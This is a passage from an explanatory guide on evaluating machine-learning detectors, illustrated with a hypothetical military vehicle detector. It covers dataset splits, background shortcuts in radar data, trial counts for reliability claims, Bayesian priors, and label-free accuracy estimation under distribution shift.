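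ATRNet-STAR shows how much a test score can depend on how images are divided between training and testing. It divides the same images in two ways. Under the random division, Shaya's network scored 90.8 percent. Under the other, it trained on two simple scenes, was tested on three cluttered scenes it had never seen, and scored 22.8 percent. The training sets differ in size and content, so the comparison is not exact, but a buyer who saw only the first score would have no idea of the second. The testers of the invented detector should keep all images from one sortie, and preferably from one site, together in either the training set or the test set.

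### Looking for misleading cues

A model can also reach the right answer through shortcut learning, in which it relies on a cue that happens to separate the training examples but has nothing to do with the task. Lanus and colleagues mention a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but learned to detect snow, because its training images lacked huskies in snow. The invented detector could learn to treat snow as a sign that no tank is present if its only winter images came from peacetime survey flights over empty land.

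The best-documented military case is MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Modern networks correctly identify about 99 percent of its test images. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* that images of one vehicle type often share the same background, so the radar echo from the ground, called clutter, can reveal the type. They cite a network trained on clutter alone that was right over 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers published warnings about this problem as early as 2004.

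Shaya repeated the test with a newer network. A network trained on images with everything blacked out except a frame of ground 16 pixels wide still scored 73.3 percent. One that saw only the vehicle and the ground next to it scored 98.5 percent. In ATRNet-STAR, which its makers designed to be harder, the background alone was enough to score 63.3 percent under the random division, 25 times the rate of guessing.

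These scores prove that the background identifies the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image would use the background. Other evidence suggests that it does. Shaya cites an earlier study in which removing the clutter from the images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, although part of that fall may have occurred because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, traced part of the problem to the relative brightness of vehicle and ground, which was similar in the training and test images. When they varied the relative brightness at random, the clutter contributed less, but large models still relied on it.

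Relying on the background lowered accuracy in new scenes. Shaya's network scored 22.8 percent on unfamiliar scenes, and 30.8 percent when it trained and tested on the vehicle alone. That gain is small compared with the drop from the 96.8 percent it scored on the scenes it trained on, so most of the failure must have some other cause. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images matched the ordinary network on complete images and scored 4 to 6 points higher on backgrounds alone, which suggests that it would rely on them more.

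The check takes only two extra training runs per dataset, by Shaya's count. Testers who cannot retrain the hypothetical detector could erase the vehicles from some images and see whether it still flags those images. If it does, it is responding to something else in the picture, perhaps tracks in the sand.

### Recording the gaps

The manual calls for a data card, a document that explains where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, what it is for, and which decisions about it affect the model's performance. Test plans must also identify which data are real and which are synthetic. Such records are hard to reconstruct later. Shaya notes that, more than 25 years after MSTAR's release, the collection details that might explain its background problem are not public.

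Lanus and colleagues propose adding coverage and gaps to the card, and illustrate its use with a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. If coverage is sufficient, the command uses the model. If not, it uses another model that covers the mission better, if there is one. Otherwise, it either warns people to supervise the model closely in the gaps, or collects or synthesises the missing data and retrains the model.

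For the invented detector, the card would record that all 24 combinations with snow are missing and that a fifth of sorties will encounter one of them. The share of sorties matters because coverage counts every combination equally, however rare or dangerous it is. Neither figure measures the size of the detector's error in those sorties, which testers can at first only bound.

Filling a gap in the training data can worsen performance in other conditions. *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models* (2025) compared aircraft detectors trained on 90 snowy images and 10 snow-free ones with detectors trained on the reverse. Over 100 repetitions, the detectors trained mostly on snow-free images generally did better on 1,000 held-out images. If few of those held-out images showed snow, this result is to be expected and is weak evidence of how the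 detectors perform in snow. The card should therefore give results for each condition.

### Factors nobody listed

An audit can check only for conditions that someone thought to list. Terrain and snow are obvious ones, but few people would have listed a missing turret before the war in Ukraine. In the invented example, a dataset could cover all 72 combinations and still contain only intact tanks.

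Some tools look for gaps in the data without a list of conditions to check against. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets* describes software that uses a trained model to convert each image into a set of numbers, then looks for images in sparsely populated regions of the resulting space. An analyst can then check whether those images have anything in common. The guide cautions that an apparent gap may be an artefact of how the software draws the plot.

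Images from the new region help more, even without labels. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) measured the distance between images from northern California and the southern Californian images on which a model had trained. Aircraft that the model missed were about twice as far from the training images as aircraft it recognised (1.99 against 0.94 on a standard measure of difference between distributions). But correctly classified images with no aircraft were further away still, at 2.34, so no single cut-off would separate right answers from wrong ones. The method also needs pictures of the unfamiliar thing. If nobody has photographed a tank without its turret, it cannot appear as an outlier, and the audit will not detect the gap.

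## What a limited number of trials can show

Testers must decide how many images or flights from the right conditions are enough. A trial is one attempt at the task, which testers score as a success or a failure. For the invented detector, a trial could be a pass over one vehicle parked on a range, with testers scoring a single image as a detection or a miss. Winter flying is expensive, so the command will want as few passes as possible.

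### Tests that allow no failures

In the simplest test, a system passes if it completes *n* trials without a failure. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, a system with true reliability *R* passes with probability *R*ⁿ. A detector that finds 90 percent of vehicles has a 35 percent chance of completing ten trials without a miss, and just under a 10 percent chance of completing 22. If a detector does complete 22 without a miss, testers would claim 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, because a detector with a true rate of 90 percent or lower would do so less than 10 percent of the time.

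A run of *n* trials without failure supports a reliability of at least *R* at confidence *C* when *R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*. The smallest sufficient *n* is ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*, rounded up.

| Reliability to be shown | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance of passing for a system with half the permitted failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 32% |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 22% |
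| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 22% |

At 95 percent confidence, the number of trials a detector must complete without a failure is roughly three divided by the permitted failure rate, so a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. A detector that fails more often than permitted then has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing, but this does not mean that a detector that has passed is 95 percent likely to meet the limit.

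The last column shows the drawback of such a strict test. A detector that truly finds 95 percent of vehicles exceeds the required 90 percent, yet it passes the 22-trial test only about a third of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would have to find about 99.5 percent. The written claim for the invented detector requires 90 percent at 95 percent confidence, which takes 29 passes without a miss over bare ground and another 29 over snow. A detector that finds 95 percent on both would get through both tests about one time in 20, so its developers would usually have to fix a model that already met the requirement.

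The remedy is to run more trials and allow some failures. If the test consists of 180 passes and allows up to 11 misses, a detector with a true rate of 90 percent is still accepted less than 5 percent of the time, but one with a true rate of 95 percent is now accepted 81 percent of the time. This takes six times as many passes, so the command has to weigh the extra winter flying against the risk of rejecting good detectors.

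### Small subgroups

Suppose the testers fly 200 passes, a fifth of them over snow, as in the northern region. The detector finds 152 of 160 vehicles over bare ground and 36 of 40 over snow. Its overall rate is 94 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 90 to 97 percent. Its rate in snow is 90 percent, exactly what the claim requires, but the interval runs from about 76 to 97 percent, so the detector might miss as few as one vehicle in 33 in snow or as many as nearly one in four.

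Testers calculate these exact intervals directly from the binomial distribution because approximating it with a bell curve works badly for small samples and rates near 100 percent. If the true detection rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of 36 or more detections in 40 passes, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of 36 or fewer. The interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so 360 detections in 400 snow passes would still leave an interval of about 87 to 93 percent.

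A perfect score in a small subgroup is especially easy to overinterpret. Waymo (2026) reports results by city for its driverless taxis. In Atlanta, the taxis had covered 5.4 million miles with no crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, a 100 percent reduction from the human rate. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30 percent of the time. The 86 percent reduction in Atlanta crashes with any injury is better evidence, because those crashes are common enough for a meaningful comparison.

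Dividing the tests into finer subgroups soon requires more trials than testers can run. Flying 29 passes for each of the 72 combinations in the invented detector's data audit would take 2,088 passes. Testers therefore have to choose the few subgroups that matter most and plan enough trials for those.

### Trials that are not independent

Video makes it easy to collect thousands of images that contain little independent information. Suppose a detector finds the vehicle in all 3,000 frames from 30 flights, with 100 frames per flight. If these were 3,000 independent trials, they would support a claim of at least 99.9 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. But frames from one flight have the same light, background and vehicle, so a detector that succeeds on one will probably succeed on the next.

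Statisticians measure this likeness by the within-flight correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if outcomes within a flight are no more alike than outcomes from different flights, and 1 if every frame in a flight has the same outcome. With *m* frames per flight, the variance of the estimated detection rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. This factor is called the design effect. If *m* is 100 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and the 3,000 frames provide about as much information as 98 independent ones. Ninety-eight trials without a miss support a reliability of about 97 percent, which allows 30 times as many misses as 99.9 percent does.

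Filming for longer would hardly help, because even 1,000 frames per flight would give an effective sample of just under 100. If the testers instead took ten frames from each of 300 flights, the total would still be 3,000 frames, but the effective sample would rise to about 811. The flights should also cover different vehicles and sites, since whatever makes one tank easy to find would affect all 300 flights over it.

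Testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier flights that included some misses, because a perfect record has no variation to estimate it from. Without an estimate, they can cautiously count each flight as one trial. Thirty flights without a miss then support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that at least 90 percent of flights would be free of misses. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) takes a more formal approach, treating the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown. The assessor states in advance how likely the trials are to be dependent.

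### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

When failures must be extremely rare, testing for them takes more trials than anyone can run. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

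Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from a real program. The model projected that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Faster-than-real-time testing helps only with systems that receive inputs rarely. A computer can score stored drone images far faster than a drone can record them, but someone still has to fly the separate sorties needed to get independent images.

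Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by calculating how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it survives another *s* hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. They also give test data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. The testing time needed was 22 times the first estimate and 70 times the second. The multiple rose because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first.

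*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, gives the best-known estimate for a learning system. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance of proving that a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers was safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet would need 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with the same confidence that its injury rate was no worse.

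Waymo has since come close to 275 million miles, the shortest of the distances for deaths. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) puts the company's total at 271 million driverless miles. Kalra and Paddock were thus too pessimistic about how quickly fleets would grow, but Waymo covered that distance while carrying passengers, so the evidence came after release. The 275 million figure also applies only if no one dies and the vehicle stays the same, whereas Waymo has kept expanding into new conditions. The distance is more than enough to measure more common harms. Through March 2026, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 0.71 per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers on similar streets.

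Testers can still show that a detector finds 90 percent of vehicles. The limit matters for rare and grave events after detection, such as an attack on an ambulance that the detector has labelled as an armoured vehicle. To show with 95 percent confidence that this happens in fewer than one in 100,000 engagements, a command would need about 300,000 engagements without such an attack, which is more than any armed force will stage.

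Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software to that degree. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Separate, simple safeguards must provide any further reliability the system needs. The analyst who reviews the hypothetical detector's flags is such a safeguard, but testers can't simply multiply the analyst's error rate by the detector's. Littlewood and Strigini point out that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a shape in the snow that the detector misidentifies may well mislead the analyst too. Testers should therefore measure how often both are wrong about the same image.

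In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) defends quantifying software reliability. Ashmore shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case, and warns that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the older papers, which object to claims of extreme reliability. Testing can demonstrate moderate reliability, and testers should measure it.

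### Adding evidence from before the trials

Bayesian methods include what the testers knew beforehand, which the calculations so far ignore. The assessor expresses their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test results to get the posterior distribution. The assessor can then tell a commander what they probably want to know, such as that there is a 95 percent probability that the detector misses fewer than one vehicle in ten. In *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) developed such methods for the Pentagon's operational test office to combine results from contractors, developmental tests, simulation and operational tests.

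A full prior contains far more detail than anyone knows, so the assessor has to invent some of it. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the invented detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao, Bishop, Povyakalo and others have developed, requires less detail. The assessor might state only that they are 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

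Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, work this out for cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most a target ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the least favourable prior for a test without failures, a system that meets the target only just meets it, and one that misses the target is only just worse than *p*. After *n* trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is then at least

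θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose an assessor is 80 percent confident, before any northern trials, that the invented detector misses at most 2 percent of vehicles. The assessor then needs 19 passes without a miss to be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 10 percent, compared with 29 under the zero-failure rule. With a prior confidence of only 10 percent, the assessor needs 61. Zhao and colleagues find that prior confidence has a similar effect in Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

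The method never supports a failure rate below the target in the prior, however many trials succeed. A single miss can also count as strong evidence that the detector does not meet the target, because the least favourable prior can treat any detector that meets it as nearly perfect. The assessor then has to justify a limit on how good a detector that meets the target could be.

One objection is that the prior already assumes the conclusion. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. Under one of the priors that allow this, the assessor already gives the system a 46 percent chance of running that long before the test begins. Similarly, the 69 million miles only raise confidence that the cars match human drivers from 90 percent to 95 percent.

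This objection is decisive if the prior reflects only the developer's optimism, but weaker if the prior rests on evidence that others can check. Zhao and colleagues suggest using, as evidence, simulation results and the verification of simple safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. They note that nobody can yet prove a learned component correct. A record of similar products also helps, but not much. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula by which an assessor who knows only that all *n* earlier projects succeeded should put the chance of success in the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 83 percent after four. The formula assumes that the new project is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

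The invented detector's good record comes from the desert, so it is a doubtful basis for a prior about snow. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), which addresses the same problem in self-driving cars, proposes giving the old record a conservative partial weight instead of accepting or discarding all of it. The assessor still has to justify the weight, and for snow it might be close to zero. Someone other than the developer should set the prior before the trials and report how many passes a sceptic would have needed. If 19 passes are enough under the chosen prior but a sceptic would have needed 61, the fielding authority can see how much of the case depends on judgement.

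Prior evidence can also support a cautious start. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators begin with limited use and expand it as safe operation gives them more confidence that the next period will be safe. A command could first let the detector assist on a few sorties where analysts also search every image themselves.

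### Planning the trials and stopping early

Testers can learn more from the same number of passes by choosing how many to fly in each kind of weather. If they leave the weather to chance, about 40 of 200 passes will be in snow. If they instead fly 100 in snow and the detector finds the vehicle on 90 of them, the interval for snow narrows to about 82 to 95 percent. They can then calculate the overall rate by weighting the snow result by one fifth, the share of passes that would normally be in snow.

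A designed experiment varies several factors at once. In 48 passes, the testers could fly half over snow and half over bare ground, and within each half use nets on half the vehicles. Every pass then helps estimate the effects of both snow and nets. The testers can also check whether nets reduce performance more in snow, although that estimate is less precise. With many factors, they have to assume that most such interactions are small, which is risky when the training data may be missing a particular combination of conditions.

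Sequential testing saves trials by letting testers stop when the answer is clear. In the method Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, testers update a ratio after each trial: the probability of the results so far if the detector is good, divided by their probability if it is bad. If good means a 95 percent detection rate and bad means 90 percent, each detection multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.90 and each miss halves it. The detector passes if the ratio reaches 16 and fails if it drops to 0.21, limits that give roughly the same error risks as the 180-trial test. A detector that never misses passes after 52 trials, and one that misses its first three vehicles fails immediately. On average, the test takes about 115 trials for a good detector and 65 for a bad one. The testers must set the limits beforehand, because stopping whenever the score looks good would make a lucky pass much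 more likely.

### Trials must resemble use

The figures in this section hold only if the trials resemble the intended use. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in operation. In advice to the Pentagon, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) asks for test sets that reflect how likely each condition is. Test flights over tanks parked in the open on a range would overstate how many the detector finds when crews hide them.

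Waymo notes that the cities it serves have no significant snowfall and that its comparison data for human drivers include none either. Its 271 million miles therefore provide no direct evidence about driving in snow. Similarly, even after 2,995 desert passes without a miss, the northern command would have to estimate the detector's performance in snow by other means.

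## Estimating performance in conditions the data do not cover

When testers have no results from some condition, they can still calculate the possible range of a system's overall performance. To narrow that range, they must make an assumption about the missing condition, and each of the usual estimation methods relies on a different one.

### The range that needs no assumption

The range calculated earlier for a detector never tested in snow follows from a general formula. If *a* is the detection rate in tested conditions and *q* is the share of targets in untested ones, the overall detection rate in the field lies between (1 − *q*)*a* and (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*. Suppose the invented detector finds 90 percent of vehicles on snow-free northern ground and 20 percent of vehicles are in snow, the gap found in the data audit. The range is then 72 to 92 percent, and adding more snow-free test images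 does not narrow it.

A range this wide is still enough for some decisions. A fielding authority that needs an overall rate of 70 percent can accept the detector, and one that needs 95 percent can reject it. But the written claim requires 90 percent in snow separately, and the range for snow alone is 0 to 100 percent.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the detector flags 5 percent of empty images in tested conditions and a fifth of empty images show snow, its overall false-alarm rate lies between 4 and 24 percent. The quiet sector has 9,900 empty images, so the detector would raise between 396 and 2,376 false alarms there. At 20 seconds each, analysts would need about 2 to 13 hours to dismiss them.

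Detectors can do very badly on unfamiliar images, so the bottom of the range is not necessarily too pessimistic. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors, which look for whatever object the user names, on aerial images without retraining them. The best found 24.7 percent of the objects, and no other found a third as many. The change from ordinary photographs to aerial ones is probably larger than the change from desert to snow, so these figures do not estimate the invented detector's performance.

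Mild assumptions can narrow the range. If snow makes vehicles no easier to find, the upper bound falls from 92 to 90 percent. If the detector finds at least half the vehicles in snow, the lower bound rises from 72 to 82 percent. Both assumptions need evidence, and even the first could be wrong, since a dark hull may stand out better against snow than against mud.

### Reweighting the test results

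Sometimes testers have results from every condition, but in proportions that differ from those in the field. They can then weight the detection rate in each condition by the share of field targets that appear in it. If *p*ₖ is that share for condition *k* and *a*ₖ is the detection rate there, the estimated field rate is the sum of *p*ₖ*a*ₖ over all conditions.

Suppose the 90 percent for snow-free ground came from such a calculation. The testers had 400 images of vehicles, 360 in fields and 40 in forest. The detector found 342 of the vehicles in fields (95 percent) and 34 of those in forest (85 percent), or 94 percent overall. In the north, half the vehicles on snow-free ground are in forest, so the reweighted rate is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 85 = 90 percent.

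The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each forest image counts 5 times (0.5/0.1) and each field image 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each image. Here it gives 144, so the 400 images provide about as much information as 144 images in the right proportions.

Reweighting fails for snow because the test set has no snow images. The weight is a condition's share in the field divided by its share in the test, so the testers would be dividing by zero. A handful of snow images would make the calculation possible, but the result would depend heavily on each one. If 4 of the 400 images showed snow, each would count 20 times, and a single miss would lower the estimated overall rate by 5 points.

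The method also assumes that only the mix has changed, and therefore that a vehicle in a northern forest is as easy to find as one in the forest where the testers took their images. Dividing forest into pine and birch would make this assumption more plausible but leave fewer images of each.

Unlabelled field images can help to establish the new mix, but only if the testers know what kind of change has occurred. In the invented busy sector, the detector flagged 22 percent of images, and 82 percent of its flags were right. Suppose it flags 5.85 percent in a new sector. One possibility is label shift, in which vehicles have become rarer but look the same as before. Vehicles then appear in 1 percent of images, and only 15 percent of the flags are right. Another possibility is covariate shift, in which the kinds of scene that the detector flags have become rarer, but each kind is as likely as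 before to contain a vehicle. In that case, 82 percent of the flags are still right, but the detector finds only 66 percent of the vehicles.

The flags are the same in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar formal example, in which any method that is right under one sort of shift must be wrong under the other. A command could distinguish the two cases only by checking some of the images.

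### What theory can promise about a new domain

Domain-adaptation theory deals with models that learn in one setting, the source, and work in another, the target. Its best-known result does not require the testers to know how the two settings are related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½*D* + 4√[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*] + λ.

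Here ε_T is the model's error rate in the target setting and ε_S is its error rate in the source. *D* measures how different the two sets of images are, counting only differences that could matter to a model of that type, and runs from 0 to 2. Testers can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. *D* is near 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes. The square-root term allows for sampling error, where *m* is the number of unlabelled images from each setting and *v* (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how many different patterns that type of model can fit. λ is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could achieve in the two settings.

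The bound gives no useful number for the invented detector. A classifier could tell desert from snow by brightness alone, so ½*D* would be close to 1 and the bound would permit an error rate of 100 percent. The sampling term alone comes to almost 2, even with 100,000 images from each region and *v* at 1,000, which is tiny for a modern network.

λ causes a different difficulty, because nobody can measure it without labelled images from the target. Suppose the enemy puts out decoys that look exactly like the tanks in the desert images. Source and target images might then be very similar, and *D* small, but no model could be right about both the tanks and the decoys. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is relative to the best joint model for this reason. An absolute bound would need a specific assumption about how the settings are related. The theorem does show why similar-looking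 images are insufficient evidence that a detector will work.

### Lines through many models

Experiments have found more regularity than this theory predicts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on the same data and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. For many kinds of shift, the points lay almost on a straight line after the researchers stretched both scales near 0 and 100 percent. For FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, they trained models on images from 2002 to 2013, tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored them on the region where they did worst. Across 162 models, the line explained 98.4 percent of the variation.

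If such a line held for snow, testers could estimate the detector's accuracy in snow from its accuracy on bare ground. But they would need labelled snow images to draw the line, and such a line does not always exist. Miller and colleagues also tested models that detect tumours in tissue slides. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

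*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate the accuracy of neural networks on unfamiliar images without labels for those images. The researchers record how often each pair of networks gives the same answer, first on familiar images and then on unfamiliar ones. They rescale these agreement rates and fit a line through them. When the points lie close to the line, the networks' accuracy tends to follow nearly the same line, so the researchers can use it to convert each network's known accuracy on familiar images into an estimate for the unfamiliar ones.

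On FMoW, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and the accuracy line 0.952. For a network that is 60 percent accurate on familiar images, the agreement line predicts about 55 percent accuracy on the new ones, and the accuracy line predicts about 53 percent. The full method, which also uses each network's own agreement rates, had an average error of 1.3 points. On the tissue slides, where agreement did not follow a line, the average error was 5.5 points. The lack of a line therefore warns users that the estimate may be poor, and most competing methods have no such warning.

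This method requires at least three networks, so a buyer needs more than the finished detector to use it. However, Baek and colleagues got good results with copies of a single network saved at different stages of training. A command could require such copies in the contract.

Later work gives reasons to distrust the lines. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that a line can result from pooling different kinds of unfamiliar image, and they found coherent subsets in which it broke down. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* traces the pattern to benchmarks that leave out harmful changes in misleading cues. Label errors can also reverse this pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to a version of FMoW that contained a misleading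 cue. Among models that fitted those labels closely, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

All of this applies to the hypothetical detector, whose training images could contain both frosted tanks that the annotators missed and a link between snow and empty land. Decoys are a worse problem because, if every network mistakes a decoy for a tank, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

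### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, and the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average score. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Calibration often fails on unfamiliar data. In an extreme case, the confidence scores of Simpson's targeting program greatly overstated its success rate.

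Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead. Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 1,000 labelled familiar images. The testers find the confidence score that 60 of the images fall below. They then run the model on 1,000 unlabelled field images, and if 150 fall below the same score, they estimate an error rate of 15 percent. The method requires only that the number of images below the threshold keeps matching the number of errors, even if the model gets different images wrong.

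On the FMoW satellite images, this estimate was wrong by about 2.7 points on average. The errors were much larger when familiar classes contained new subtypes, averaging 7 to 18 points across four datasets. A detector trained on older tanks would face this kind of shift when a new type of tank appeared.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work in general. Two regions could produce exactly the same images, even though a certain shape is always a tank in one and always a decoy in the other. The model would give the same answers with the same confidence in both, so any estimate based on unlabelled images would also be the same, although the true accuracy would differ. Testers can therefore determine accuracy only if their assumptions, the source data and the unlabelled images are together enough to establish the correct labels. Unless testers restrict the kind of model or shift,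 estimating the model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new region.

The most relevant test on defence-like data is reported in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). Zang, Lin and colleagues used radar recordings of ships, buoys and an added simulated target off Yantai, China, over three days in November 2022. The clutter from waves changed from hour to hour. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording, estimated its error rate on the 70 others, and compared the estimates with the true rates. In this comparison, they gave equal weight to each band of true error rates so that poor estimates on the hard recordings would not be masked by the many easy ones.

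| Method (target or no target) | Average error of the estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Average confidence | 32.2 |
| Confidence threshold | 27.1 |
| Comparison with known target proportions | 3.8 |
| The same, with a threshold | 2.2 |

The confidence methods mostly underestimated the detector's error rate, and they were furthest off when the detector was doing worst. A command that relied on them would therefore get the least warning when the detector was making the most errors.

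The two better methods, both new, compare the detector's outputs with the proportions of targets and empty cells in the training data, and estimate the error rate from how much probability would have to move to make the two match. Zang and colleagues assume that these proportions stay the same in use. That is reasonable when the buoys are fixed and the clutter changes, but the proportion of images containing tanks can change when an enemy moves them. If vehicles appear in 20 percent of training images but only 1 percent of field images, a perfect and fully confident detector would get an estimated error rate of 19 percent. If vehicles appear in 20 percent of both, a detector that confidently flagged 20 percent of field images, all wrongly, would get an estimate of zero.

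One result is safer to use because it needs no assumption about clutter or confidence. A detector's error rate is at least the difference between the share of images it flags and the share that really show vehicles. If another source establishes that 20 percent of images show vehicles and the detector flags 5 percent, it must be wrong about at least 15 percent of all the images. The method does need a trustworthy count of the images that show vehicles.

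Rare targets create a further problem because these methods estimate accuracy, while the command wants to know the detection rate. In the quiet sector only 1 percent of images show a vehicle, so a detector that goes from finding 90 percent of vehicles to finding none loses only 0.9 points of accuracy. Even the 1.3-point average error that Baek and colleagues achieved on satellite images could hide this loss. Separate estimates for each class can help. In a test on cardiac images from two rare classes, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrated each class separately and reduced the error of one calibrated confidence estimate from 9.8 points to 4.4. This result is encouraging, but a test on medical images is weak evidence that the method would work for detecting tanks.

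For detectors that draw a box around each object, a performance estimate must also account for whether the box is in the right place. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) addresses this by corrupting images to varying degrees and learning how a score computed without labels relates to performance. That relation may not hold for a different kind of change. Garg and colleagues fitted a similar relation for an older confidence method on familiar subtypes. On new subtypes, its estimates were still wrong by 13 points on average, compared with 10 for their own threshold method, which needed no such fitting.

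### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's output to achieve a stated error rate, rather than estimating how often the model is right. Suppose testers have 99 snow-free vehicle images that the developer never used. They run the detector on them, rank the scores, and set the detector to flag any image that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. If the next vehicle comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of missing it, whatever model produced the scores.

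This guarantee is an average over vehicles and over possible sets of 99 images, so coverage may be below 90 percent in some kinds of terrain. It also requires calibration and field images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if some vehicles are in snow but none of the 99 images show it. If a fifth of vehicles are in snow, the guarantee for the whole population drops to 72 percent, the bottom of the assumption-free range.

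A weighted version of the method corrects for a known covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble those from the field. It has the same weakness as reweighting but fails more safely. When a new image comes from a condition that is too rare in the calibration set, the weighted method cannot exclude either answer, so a detector that follows it would have to flag the image. The command would keep its detection rate in snow, but analysts would have to search all the snow images themselves.

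### Shifting the test data on purpose

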